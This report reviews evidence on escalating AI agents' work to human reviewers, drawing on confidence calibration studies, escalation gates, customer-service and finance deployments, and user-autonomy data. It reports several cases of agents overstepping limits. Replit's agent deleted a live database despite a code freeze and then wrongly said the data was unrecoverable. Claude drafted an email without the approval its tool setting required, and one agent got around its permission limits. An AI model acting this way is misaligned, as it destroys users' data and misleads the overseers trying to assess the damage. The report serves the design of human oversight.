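The researchers tested 15 models, asking each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models, and Claude models were particularly well calibrated on both the airline tasks and the GAIA research questions. Discrimination had generally improved on the airline tasks but not noticeably on GAIA, where it was worse in some of the newest models. Both measures were modestly worse on harder GAIA tasks, though this varied a lot between models.

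The airline result is more relevant to customer service but less certain, because a strong model fails only a few of the 26 tasks and its discrimination score rests on those failures. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers have deliberately trained for calibration, which would explain why it has improved faster than discrimination. Even if a new model is reported to be better calibrated, a firm should still test on its own cases whether the model is less confident when it is wrong.

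### Confidence and review in 750 clinical audits

Chatrath and colleagues tested how much human review different agents need to reach the same reliability. They used 750 cases from CliniCARE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers an audit question, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent can answer yes, no, that data is missing, or that the case is medically ambiguous, and it states its confidence.

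The researchers ran 16 agent systems on every case and split the cases at random into two halves of 375. On the first half, they chose the confidence threshold for each system that sent the fewest cases to a person while meeting the reliability target. They then tested that threshold, unchanged, on the second half. A system qualified at a target of 76% only if the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its reliability was at least 76%. Instead of having people review the escalated cases, they assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right.

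The table shows nine of the 16 systems. The first two columns of figures come from the first half of the cases and the rest from the second half.

| System | Correct with no review | Discrimination | Cases sent to a person | Estimated system reliability | Lowest reviewer accuracy at which it qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 21.3% | 84.3% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.680 | 22.4% | 83.9% | 69.0% |
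| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.9% | 0.645 | 41.6% | 79.6% | 89.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.676 | 33.9% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 61.9% | 87.4% | 75.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 76.2% | Does not qualify |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

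GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more review because its confidence is worse at separating its correct audits from its wrong ones. If each agent was as accurate on the second half as on the first, about 64% of the audits that GPT-5.4 escalated were already correct, compared with about 46% for Sonnet 5. Across the 16 systems, this ability to discriminate was almost unrelated to accuracy (a correlation of −0.12), so a leaderboard of success rates gives a firm little idea of how well an agent's confidence will pick out the cases that need review.

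Better discrimination did not always mean less review. Qwen-3.7-Plus is as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and has a better discrimination score, but it needed nearly twice as much review. A threshold can fall only between confidence values that the agent outputs, and the nearest usable threshold for Qwen gave a reliability of 87.4%, far above the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five different values, and only reviewing every case met the target. Chatrath and colleagues therefore advise comparing systems over a range of targets.

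GLM-5.2 shows why the second half of the cases matters. It needed the least review of any system and its estimated reliability was just above the target, but the lower end of its interval was 72.5%. Even perfect reviewers could not have made it qualify, since they would see only 11% of its cases. Because a threshold can look better on the first half than it really is, the researchers had aimed five points above each target when choosing thresholds. Across all the targets they tested, 95% of the chosen policies qualified with this margin and 46% without it.

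The results depend on how accurate reviewers are assumed to be. With the same thresholds, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3 would no longer qualify if reviewers got 80% of escalated cases right instead of 90%. At 75%, only five of the 16 systems would still qualify. Reviewer accuracy matters more for systems that escalate more cases. Each percentage point changes GPT-5.4's system reliability by about 0.4 points and GPT-5.5's by about 0.2.

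The 76% target is also very low. It allows almost a quarter of audits to be wrong, and the three most accurate agents got 75.7% right without any review. When the target rose to 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to a person. No target above 90% was reachable, because the assumed reviewers were only 90% accurate. Better reviewers would not have solved the problem, because even the best system got only 83.7% right on the half of cases where it was most confident. If perfect reviewers handled the other half, about 92% of all cases would be right.

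The study is therefore good evidence that agents with equal success rates can need very different amounts of review. It does not support the idea that stated confidence can bring an agent with 75% accuracy up to 99% while still letting it handle many cases without review. It covers one kind of task, in which the agent writes a report and changes nothing, and it treats every wrong verdict as equally serious.

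### Disagreement between repeated runs

A firm can also run the agent several times on the same case and send the case to a person if the proposed final actions differ. It should ignore differences in the order of the steps that led to those actions. Each run must stop before it acts, since three runs on a live system could pay the same refund three times.

This works better when the agent fails on some runs of a case but not others. The erratic agent from the earlier comparison has a 90% chance of success on every run. If its wrong runs always propose the same wrong refund, three runs agree on the right answer in 72.9% of cases and on the wrong one in 0.1%. A firm that accepts only unanimous results would therefore leave 73% of cases to the agent, which would get 99.9% of them right. The predictable agent gives the same answer on all three runs, right or wrong, so no cases go to staff and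 accuracy stays at 90%.

Real agents fall in between. Most of Claude Opus 5's failures in Thinkingbox-Bench were on tasks that it never passed, and repeated runs would catch those failures only when the wrong results differ. The extra runs also cost money, which Chatrath and colleagues count as part of the cost of running the system.

Evidence against an error can also turn up within a single run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on 95 failed runs from groups of cooperating agents. In 72% of them, a message or tool result had contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A separate program that compares the agent's beliefs with what its tools returned could therefore be a useful trigger for human review. The study covered only failed runs, so it cannot show how often such a program would raise false alarms. Claude, an AI model, did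 the annotation and rated its confidence as high on fewer than half of the records.

### Unfamiliar cases

Confidence and disagreement both come from the agent, but a firm can also use its own records to escalate cases unlike those it has handled before. Pal and Bhattacharya tested such a trigger on their purchase-to-pay log. They defined a situation by the last recorded activity, the item type, how the company verifies the invoice, the amount of money, and whether a person or a system was acting.

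Their escalation gate sends a step to a person if any of three conditions holds:

- The log contains fewer than 50 examples of the situation.
- What happened next in that situation varied too much.
- The sums involved in that situation are typically large.

The variation in next steps was measured in bits, so two equally likely next steps amount to one bit and four amount to two. The most varied situations were mainly those where staff changed approvals, prices or delivery details.

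With the gate's limit set at two bits, the agent made 72.2% of decisions alone but handled only 49.6% of whole cases alone, because a single escalated step brings a person into the case. A stricter limit of 1.5 bits lowered those shares to 53.3% and 7.1%. A firm that counts the decisions its agent makes alone can therefore greatly overestimate how many cases need no staff time.

The big jump between the two limits came from a few common situations. In the most recent fifth of the cases, 33 situations fell between 1.5 and 2 bits. They accounted for 13.4% of decisions, but 69.1% of cases passed through at least one of them. Most involved creating an order, recording a delivery or recording an invoice. A firm that wants to free up staff would probably gain most by making the agent reliable in a few of these situations.

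Pal and Bhattacharya then ran their simulated agent, which always picks the most common next step, on that most recent fifth (50,347 cases).

| Limit on variation | Agent's own steps that matched the log | Cases finished with no escalation and no mismatch | Steps sent to a person, per case | Cases with no mismatch, if people are always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 68.4% | 3.3% | 3.02 | 55.6% |
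| 2 bits | 63.7% | 16.1% | 2.26 | 49.6% |
| 2.25 bits | 61.5% | 23.1% | 1.90 | 45.2% |

At two bits, the agent handled 42.3% of these later cases entirely alone, but it did so while matching the log at every step in only 16.1% of all cases. About three in five of the cases it handled alone therefore contained at least one mismatch. The last column assumes that h is 100%, so its figures would be lower with real staff.

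These mismatch rates do not measure how often a real agent would make a mistake, because a sensible step counts as wrong if the company's log shows a different one. Some steps are also not really decisions. For example, whether a delivery or an invoice arrives first can depend on the supplier, and an agent that guesses wrong has not harmed anyone. The log also cannot show what would have happened after a different step. As Pal and Bhattacharya acknowledge, testing an agent against a log is no substitute for evaluating it in live use.

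The simulated agent is much simpler than a language model. It never chooses a rare step, so the gate only has to count how often each situation occurred. A language-model agent might choose an unusual step in a familiar situation, so a firm would also have to count past examples of the step. Even so, the approach lets a firm estimate, before it builds an agent, how much staff time an escalation rule would need.

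### Whether a person's help would change the result

All these triggers look for cases the agent may get wrong. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, argue that the firm should instead escalate when help is likely to improve the result. Suppose a customer says that a bottle arrived cracked, but she has no photograph. The agent may be very unsure whether to believe her, but a member of staff with the same information has no better way to tell. By contrast, in one of the paper's examples, an agent confidently classifies a patient with Alzheimer's as healthy and so doesn't ask for help, although a clinician could have ordered the tests that would correct the error.

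The missed-support error is the share of cases in which the agent acted alone, counted only among cases where help would have improved the result. The goal is to ask for help as rarely as possible while keeping this error below a chosen limit. The best policy is provably to estimate, for each case, the probability that help would improve the result, and to ask for help when the estimate is above a threshold.

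A firm learns whether help would have mattered only when it asks for help. The method therefore sends every case above the threshold to a person, along with a small random share of the cases below it. If a random check finds that help was needed, the threshold drops sharply, so more cases go to people. If help proves useful on a case above the threshold, the threshold rises slightly. The large and small adjustments balance when the missed-support error is at its limit.

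In tests on medical diagnosis, database queries, household planning and mathematics, an agent using the method asked for help much less often than one that decided for itself when to ask, with a similar or lower rate of missed support. The random checks do the same job as sample checks on unreviewed refunds, but staff see the refund before it goes out, which matters when the firm cannot reverse the action.

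### Returning control to the agent

Returning control to the agent is simple after an approval. Once a member of staff approves a $400 refund, the agent issues it, updates the stock record and writes to the customer. But when a person has taken over because something went wrong, the firm has to make sure the cause is gone before the agent resumes.

Restarting the agent from an earlier point often doesn't fix a failed run. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, it would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restarted agent would have followed again. Errors typically began about a fifth of the way through a run and became visible much later, so the person who takes over has to look back well before the first symptom. They also have to check which of the agent's actions have already taken effect, since a restarted agent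 may repeat a payment that has gone through.

An agent may also need closer checking for a while after an error. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* tested whether past errors help to predict later ones, using 163 sessions of coding agents at work and 950 benchmark runs containing 270 failures. On both datasets, models that took earlier errors into account predicted new ones better than models that did not. The evidence is preliminary, because the researchers selected the coding sessions and their error labels are provisional.

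The paper uses this finding in a model of a supervisor who can switch between directing the work and leaving it to the agent. In the model, each error raises the risk of another, and the effect fades with time. The model also penalizes every switch, so the supervisor should avoid taking over and handing back repeatedly. A firm could do this with two limits, taking control when the estimated risk passes the higher one and returning it only when the risk falls below the lower one. A trained switching policy scored better than leaving either the person or the agent in charge throughout, but only in simulations. The model also assumes that the supervisor notices each error quickly. If errors come to light days later, as wrong refunds often do, the agent may appear to have recovered while it is still making them.

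## How firms divide work between agents and people

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on how firms use such arrangements. It draws on interviews with 20 teams that run agents for real users and a survey of people who build them. It reports that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes and that 74% depend mainly on people to evaluate their output, though both figures rest on fewer answers than the study's size suggests.

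### Agents in production in 2025

*Measuring Agents in Production* reports 306 survey respondents in its 2025 abstract and 86 in its ICML 2026 conference version, but both figures come from the same survey. Of the 306 people who gave valid answers, 86 explicitly described a system in production or in a pilot, and the main findings were always based on those 86. Only 111 respondents said what stage their system had reached, so most of the people left out had not answered that question.

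Because every question was optional, the percentages rest on even fewer answers, 60 for the 68% figure and 31 for the 74% figure. The 95% confidence interval for the 74% figure runs from about 57% to 86%. That interval assumes a random sample, but Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through conferences, online courses and professional networks.

The 74% figure is also weaker evidence than the abstract implies. Respondents could choose several evaluation methods, and 52% also used a language model as a judge. The question covered testing during development as well as checks on live output, so the figure is not the share of firms where staff approve each action. The 68% figure measures how long an agent runs, not what it may do. A support agent can look up an order and refund it in fewer than five steps, so a ten-step limit would not ensure that a person reviews the refund first.

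In 16 of the 20 cases covered by the interviews, the agent follows a sequence of tasks that the team fixed in advance. Only five agents must respond immediately, such as those that talk to customers by voice. The other 15 can take minutes or longer, and in seven of those cases a person reviews the work without time pressure. Several teams released their agents to their own employees first, because colleagues can step in and mistakes do less harm. In the survey, 52% of deployed agents mainly served employees and 40% served customers.

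Pan and colleagues collected these data between April and November 2025, when the teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Firms may have loosened their limits since then.

### Customer service

Intercom, which sells customer-service software, publishes more about its agent than most firms do. The agent, Fin, answers customers by chat, email and phone without anyone approving the answers. It can also follow procedures the client firm has written, which may involve reading and changing records in other systems.

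According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a help page on Intercom's billing, Fin hands a conversation to staff when:

- the customer asks for a person or shows frustration
- Fin cannot answer the question
- a procedure fails, or its instructions call for a handoff
- a rule set by the client firm applies.

Intercom's resolution rate is the share of conversations that its AI agent, Fin, resolves without a person. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) gives an average of 67% across more than 7,000 client teams and says the rate has risen every month. The other 33% includes conversations that customers abandoned before Fin answered, as well as those handed to people. Anthropic's undated marketing page *Intercom provides customer service tech that delivers up to 86% resolution rates* gives an average of 51%, which is probably an earlier figure. Both averages come from vendors, and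 no outside body appears to have checked them.

Intercom used to charge clients only when its AI agent, Fin, resolved a conversation alone. Since March 2026 it has also charged $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that the client designed to end with a handoff to staff. Intercom says it made the change because clients' policies often require a person to confirm work such as subscription changes and billing disputes, after Fin has gathered the facts and done some of the steps. Intercom now gets paid for these planned handoffs, so it has one less reason to keep people out of such cases.

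Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example of a firm that returned to human agents, though the change was smaller than many accounts suggest. In 2024 it stopped hiring and said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service agents (Fortune, 2024). In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said Klarna had given cost too much weight and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025).

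Klarna then began recruiting freelancers to work remotely. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski hoped the freelancers would eventually replace the few thousand human agents Klarna used through outsourcing firms, and that customers would always be able to reach a person. According to ITPro, he later made clear that the company was not planning to rehire on a large scale.

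The assistant's workload seems to have grown in the meantime. According to Sacra's analyst note *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, the assistant handled about two thirds of chats in its first month, and by early 2026 Klarna said it was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents. So Klarna kept the division of labour and made it easier for customers to leave the assistant. The headcount figures are Klarna's own and measure volume. Siemiatkowski gave no error rate with his remark about quality, so other firms cannot tell from it how unreliable an assistant has to be before customers need an easier way to leave it.

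### Why a resolution rate is not a correctness rate

Fin's resolution rate combines two kinds of conversation. In a confirmed resolution, the customer says the answer helped. In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. According to Sher's page, a frustrated customer who leaves counts as an assumed resolution, and Intercom charges for it. If Fin detects the frustration and hands the customer to staff, Intercom does not charge.

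Intercom deducts a resolution if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. It counts a conversation as abandoned rather than resolved if Fin's last message was a question and the customer never replied. But a user on Intercom's forum points out in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026) that the deduction misses customers who email or phone instead.

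Client firms have described other gaps on the same forum. In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, bosbeest complained that a conversation still counted as resolved when staff corrected a wrong answer before the customer asked for a person. In a reply to bosbeest's other thread, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, Intercom confirmed that a staff reply does not by itself cancel a resolution. Wright (2026), in *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved*, reported that many of her firm's assumed resolutions had not solved the customer's problem. After she added an instruction to pass inactive conversations to staff, Fin sent them everything, even basic questions.

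These complaints come from a few dissatisfied users, and assumed resolutions include many correct answers to customers who saw no need to say thank you. One user estimates in *How do you improve your confirmed resolution rate?* that at least a third of their assumed resolutions were correct.

Uncertainty about assumed resolutions can greatly change the estimate of Fin's accuracy. Suppose Fin resolves 670 of 1,000 conversations, 300 of them confirmed and 370 assumed. If all the confirmed answers and a third of the assumed ones are right, Fin is right in 423 of the 670, or 63%. If 90% of the assumed ones are right, the figure is 94%. The resolution rate is 67% in both cases. That rate is the autonomous share, so the firm also needs the accepted-case accuracy to calculate how reliable agent and staff are together.

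A customer's confirmation does not prove that the agent's answer was correct either. The Air Canada passenger would probably have told the chatbot that its answer helped, since he learned it was wrong only when the airline refused his claim. Customers can judge whether an answer was clear and whether their problem has gone away, but they often cannot judge whether the answer followed the firm's policy.

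Intercom also uses a stricter definition in its glossary page *Autonomous Resolution*, which requires the agent to confirm the result with the customer. A firm that compares vendors therefore needs to ask how each one counts conversations in which the customer doesn't reply. It still has to check a random sample of the resolved conversations to learn how accurate the agent is.

### Banks, insurers and payment companies

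In finance, the documented agents mostly prepare work for people. Hsu and colleagues relay two examples from the firms' own accounts. At DBS, a Singaporean bank, agents draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. Stripe, a payments company, merges more than 1,300 pull requests (proposed code changes) a week that agents wrote and people reviewed. The agents read files and write drafts without review, but a draft has no effect until a person uses or accepts it.

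Neither figure measures how reliable the agents are. Stripe's figure includes only changes that passed review, and a firm that accepted 1,300 changes could have rejected 50 others or 5,000. The rejection rate would be more useful to another firm deciding how much review it needs.

In one of the anonymous cases that Pan and colleagues studied, an agent prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. A language model scores confidence in each response, and low-scoring cases go to experts. The experts also check a random share of the high-scoring cases, which lets the team see whether the scores can be trusted.

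That random check is especially valuable here because the team otherwise hears about a mistake only when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed. By then the agent may have made the same mistake many times.

The larger change in 2026 is who builds the agents. BNY, a US bank, says that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on an internal platform, and Stripe connects a single agent service to more than 1,000 skills and tools that its teams keep changing. Hsu and colleagues argue that judging such agents one at a time would reveal little, since a fault in a shared tool would appear in all of them at once. They propose setting limits on the platform itself, including a maximum level of autonomy for any agent built on it.

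Their hypothetical examples of those levels show where a person might step in. A loan agent at the middle level checks income and credit history and fills in the application, but it stops for approval before each write to a system. At the next level up, an agent that monitors trades closes low-scoring alerts on its own and records its reasons. Alerts that involve an unknown pattern or a security on the firm's restricted list go to a person.

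### Operations and software

The difference between agents that propose changes and agents that apply them is clearest in software teams. The table compares three of the cases from Pan and colleagues' study with Stripe's coding agents and the default settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

| Agent | What it does without review | What happens before a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
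| Incident diagnosis | Reads systems through a restricted interface and writes bug reports | An engineer reviews the report and makes any change |
| Software operations assistant | Recommends actions | Engineers carry them out |
| Code migration | Writes and tests changes in a copy of the live system | Automatic tests must pass before the code is merged |
| Stripe's coding agents | Write pull requests | A person reviews each one |
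| Claude Code, default settings | Proposes actions | The user approves each action |

The migration agent has the most freedom. It was the only agent in the 20 cases that explored without a fixed plan, and a software check approves its changes. This freedom is reasonable because the agent works in a copy, where a failed attempt damages nothing, and because the team can test the result. Code moved to a new version of the same software should do what it did before. Refund decisions have no comparable test, because whether a customer deserved the money depends on facts that may not be in the database.

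By mid-2026 some products had also begun to use software to approve agents' actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in late May and early June. Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex asked the user for approval by default, but both also appeared to use AI to review some actions. In one test, Claude created an email draft without asking, although the researchers had set the tool to "Needs approval". Codex users could turn automatic review on or off only for all tools in a session at once. Automatic reviewers can also be stricter than the user. ChatGPT refused one request even after the researchers had vouched for the email involved.

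Automatic approval can fail when a command does more than its name suggests. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two such failures in Claude Code's Auto Mode, a setting that approves commands in the user's place. In one, the user asked the agent to deploy a project with a supplied tool, and the tool also overwrote a source file. In the other, a command for updating a database also deleted three of its tables. Both commands were what the user had asked for, so a person who read only the command might well have approved them too.

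The paper's remedy is to run the command in an isolated copy first and give the approver a short report of what changed. In the database case, the report showed the file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The approver blocked the command and explained why, and the agent then made a backup and ran only the part that updated the database. The typical report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the full record of the run, and approval took about as long as before. Two chosen cases cannot show how often Auto Mode makes this kind of mistake, but they suggest that a reviewer needs to see an action's effects. A person who approves refunds would likewise benefit from seeing the customer's balance before and after.

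### How autonomy grows with experience

Firms' policies only partly determine how work is divided, because individual users also decide how closely to watch an agent. Anthropic measured this among Claude Code users between late 2025 and early 2026. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages).

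Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they stop approving each action and instead step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but other explanations would produce some of the same pattern. People for whom the agent works badly probably stop using it long before their 750th session, so those who remain may have easier work or better results. Some may just have got round to changing the default settings. Interruptions also don't always catch errors. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

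*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, found that users interrupted Claude Code in roughly 4% to 5% of cases, but after about 46% of prompts they let it finish and then corrected it. These users can review the work afterward because they can read and run the code.

The two studies differ on how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In *SWE-chat*, Claude Code asked in about 3% of cases, less often than users interrupted. A firm should therefore count how often a coding agent asks questions in the firm's own work before relying on them as the main escalation trigger.

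Anthropic also argues that people give its agents less freedom than the models could handle. In Anthropic's internal use, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of times a person stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also compares METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours with the length of turns in Claude Code, where only one in a thousand lasted more than about 42 minutes.

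The comparison between METR's figure and Claude Code's is weak, as Anthropic partly acknowledges, because METR measures how long a task would take a person, while Claude Code's figure measures how long the agent runs. METR's figure is also for a 50% success rate. It would be much shorter at the success rates most firms need, so some of the caution Anthropic observed may be sensible.

None of these users had to show that the agent met a required error rate before they reduced their supervision. They relied on their own experience, mostly in a field where mistakes are visible and easy to undo. A finance team that did the same would have much less evidence of the agent's reliability, since wrong payments may go unnoticed for weeks.

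### Limits on what the agent may do

Firms do not seem to use benchmark scores to decide how to divide work between agents and people. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 evaluated their agent without a benchmark. In their survey, only 39% of those who answered had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the same job. Yet respondents named reliability and related technical problems as their biggest challenge far more often than anything else.

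The teams put agents into production by restricting what they could do. Six gave their agents read-only access, three kept them in isolated or simulated environments, and one built a layer that hid the live tools from its agents. When agents served outside customers, teams tended to set the sequence of actions in advance and require human approval at critical steps.

Removing an agent's permission to change a system can greatly lower the reliability it needs. Suppose a correct diagnosis of a computer fault saves an engineer $75 of time and a wrong one wastes $25. An agent that only writes diagnoses is worth using if it is right more than 25% of the time. If the same agent applies its own fix, and a wrong fix causes an outage that costs $5,000, it has to be right more than 98.5% of the time. Current agents easily exceed the first level on office benchmarks but rarely reach the second.

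In the survey, agents in production take fewer steps on their own than agents in the full set, which includes prototypes and research systems. Teams may tighten the limits before release, or more restricted projects may be more likely to reach release. The survey has no comparable group of failed deployments, so it cannot show whether the restrictions made these agents succeed. Either way, the firms gave up some of the benefit, since a person still has to read the diagnosis and make the change.

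Restrictions also have to hold in practice. One team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, and found that the agent could get around those limits when tools and documents had conflicting permissions. Some products give users little control over the agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found that users of five could not easily intervene while the agent was working on a request. *How Agents Ask for Permission* found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode.

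Hsu and colleagues propose that the platforms on which bank staff build agents should make forbidden actions unavailable in software, as well as prohibited by policy. Testers would then try to break the limit from inside an ordinary session, and a single session that succeeded would show that the limit does not hold.

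## Why inconsistent agents are hard to oversee

However tightly a firm limits an agent's tools, a person usually still has to decide which of its actions deserve a close look. That is much easier if the agent's failures follow a pattern. The case against inconsistent agents has three steps:

1. People who cannot check everything rely on knowing which cases the agent gets wrong.
2. An inconsistent agent gets some cases wrong that it has got right before.
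3. So its record on a kind of case is weaker ground for leaving that kind unreviewed.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who described checking its work less after repeated success. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Reviewers who have to approve every action an agent takes probably also pay less attention after repeated success.

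Benchmarks support the second step. GPT-5.4, for example, passed most Thinkingbox-Bench tasks at least once but only a quarter of them on every attempt.

A record of passed tests is weaker evidence when an agent is inconsistent, though it still has some value. An agent that gets 5% of address changes wrong at random will pass five test changes in a row 77% of the time, so a firm learns little from five passes. If the agent always treated the same case the same way, one pass would show that it handles that case correctly.

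A consistent agent may still handle similar cases differently, though. It may get "cancel my subscription" right every time and fail on "end my plan". Its record therefore carries over only to cases that resemble past ones in the ways that affect the agent. Inconsistency also matters less as agents become more accurate. If an agent gets 99.9% of cases right, two runs on the same case will differ at most 0.2% of the time, however its errors are spread across cases.

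### Debugging, audits and unequal treatment

When a customer complains, an engineer usually starts by rerunning the same case to see what goes wrong. If the agent fails that case one time in ten, the rerun will probably succeed. The engineer would need 22 reruns to have a 90% chance of seeing the fault at least once, or 114 if the agent fails one time in 50. Confirming a repair takes just as many reruns, because an agent that still fails one time in ten has about a 10% chance of passing 22 in a row. Setting the temperature to zero does not solve this, since Rabanser and colleagues still saw results vary at that setting. Because the firm may never see the fault again, it needs a complete log of the original run, including every tool call and its result.

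Inconsistent agents are also harder to audit. Suppose a shop's requests fall into 20 equally common kinds, and an auditor checks ten cases of each kind every week. A predictable agent that always fails one kind and handles the rest correctly has a 5% error rate. In the first week the auditor finds that all ten cases of that kind are wrong, sends that kind to staff and can then check the other 19 lightly. An erratic agent with the same error rate fails 5% of every kind. In a typical week the auditor will find no errors in about 12 of the 20 kinds, but those kinds will vary from week to week. If the auditor stopped checking them, most of the agent's errors would be in kinds no one was checking, so the audit has to keep sampling every kind.

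Customers with identical cases can also get different answers. If an agent approves a given refund request on three attempts out of five, two customers who make that request will get opposite decisions 48% of the time. The firm cannot explain the difference by pointing to its policy, which was the same for both. A customer can also exploit the inconsistency by asking again. If the agent wrongly approves a request one time in ten, someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting the money. Software can prevent this by storing the first decision and applying it to repeat requests, but two different customers could still get different answers.

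### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who had been using the agent to build an app. Replit's chief executive responded to the incident (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). The agent deleted the database during a code freeze, an instruction to stop making changes. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them.

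Lemkin had some warning before the deletion. Tom's Hardware reports that he had already complained of unauthorised changes, overwritten code and invented data, but still seemed positive about the tool at the end of the eighth day. He discovered the deletion on the ninth.

The agent then told him that he could not recover the data. The Stack reported that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes, and a press article reproduced on the university blog *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says Replit recovered the data. An overseer who asks the agent how bad the damage is relies on the same system that caused it.

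Nobody reran Lemkin's session, so nobody knows whether the agent would have deleted the database every time or once in a thousand attempts. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether agents behave differently when a task is repeated. It is better evidence that earlier useful work is a poor reason to trust an agent with a destructive action, and that a plain-language instruction does not prevent one. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model produces such explanations on request, and this one may have nothing to do with the cause. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said afterwards that the company was introducing automatic separation between development and live databases, which protects the live data however the agent behaves on a particular run.

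### Replies to the argument

A consistent mistake can do more damage than a random one. An agent that always misreads one clause of a returns policy will get every affected refund wrong until somebody notices, and customers may learn to exploit it. Random errors can be easier to detect because they show up as differences between repeated runs.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found both inconsistent labels and confident mistakes when a language model sorted agents' tools by consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. In one test, the model labeled each of 20 tools ten times. Its labels never changed for the ten clear tools, but five of the ten ambiguous ones received different action labels on different runs. Comparing runs would have flagged those five. In a wider test, a rule that blocked one category of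 action failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category. Sending low-confidence labels to a person reduced this only to 11%, so the model made most of these dangerous mistakes with high confidence.

The advantage reverses once the firm knows about an error. The firm can search its records for every refund that involved the misread clause and correct them together, whereas random errors have no common feature to search for. A consistent agent is therefore easier to oversee if the firm checks enough cases of each kind to find its faults early, but it may be more dangerous without those checks.

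Another reply is that people are inconsistent too. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) reports that experienced radiologists classing chest X-rays as normal or abnormal contradicted themselves 20% of the time when they saw the same image again. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every case would contradict itself on 18% of the cases it handled twice. *Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, describes an insurance company whose underwriters priced the same risks independently. Two underwriters' prices typically differed by 55%, although executives had expected about 10%.

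Yan's study gives a rough figure for how consistently people supervise agents. Participants said beforehand how they wanted an assistant to handle certain actions, and their later outcomes matched those preferences only about 75% of the time. Some of the mismatch may be reasonable, because the later decisions came with a specific task and more context.

Given these figures, inconsistency alone is a weak reason to reject an agent, especially for work where people disagree as much. But an inconsistent agent is still hard to supervise. Firms have had a long time to develop checks on human inconsistency, such as second signatures and appeals, and a manager often knows which clerk is careless or which shift is overstretched. When an agent's errors are random, its supervisor has no similar way to tell which decisions to check.

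Human reviewers' standards can also change. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use a web-browsing agent. Several changed their idea of a correct result during the task. One asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, noticed the agent had found only five of the six, and decided that was probably good enough.

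### Why people miss errors in reliable systems

Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why reviewers struggle with systems that mostly work. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Her argument has several parts:

- Designers install the machine because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly.
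- People cannot watch closely for long when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge cites evidence that attention fades after about half an hour.
- Operators who no longer do the work lose the skill and the current knowledge they would need to take over.
- The cases that reach the operator are the unusual ones, which demand more skill than the routine work did.

Lisanne Bainbridge concluded in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in training operators. A finance clerk who approves an agent's invoices is in a similar position, but has to decide on each one.

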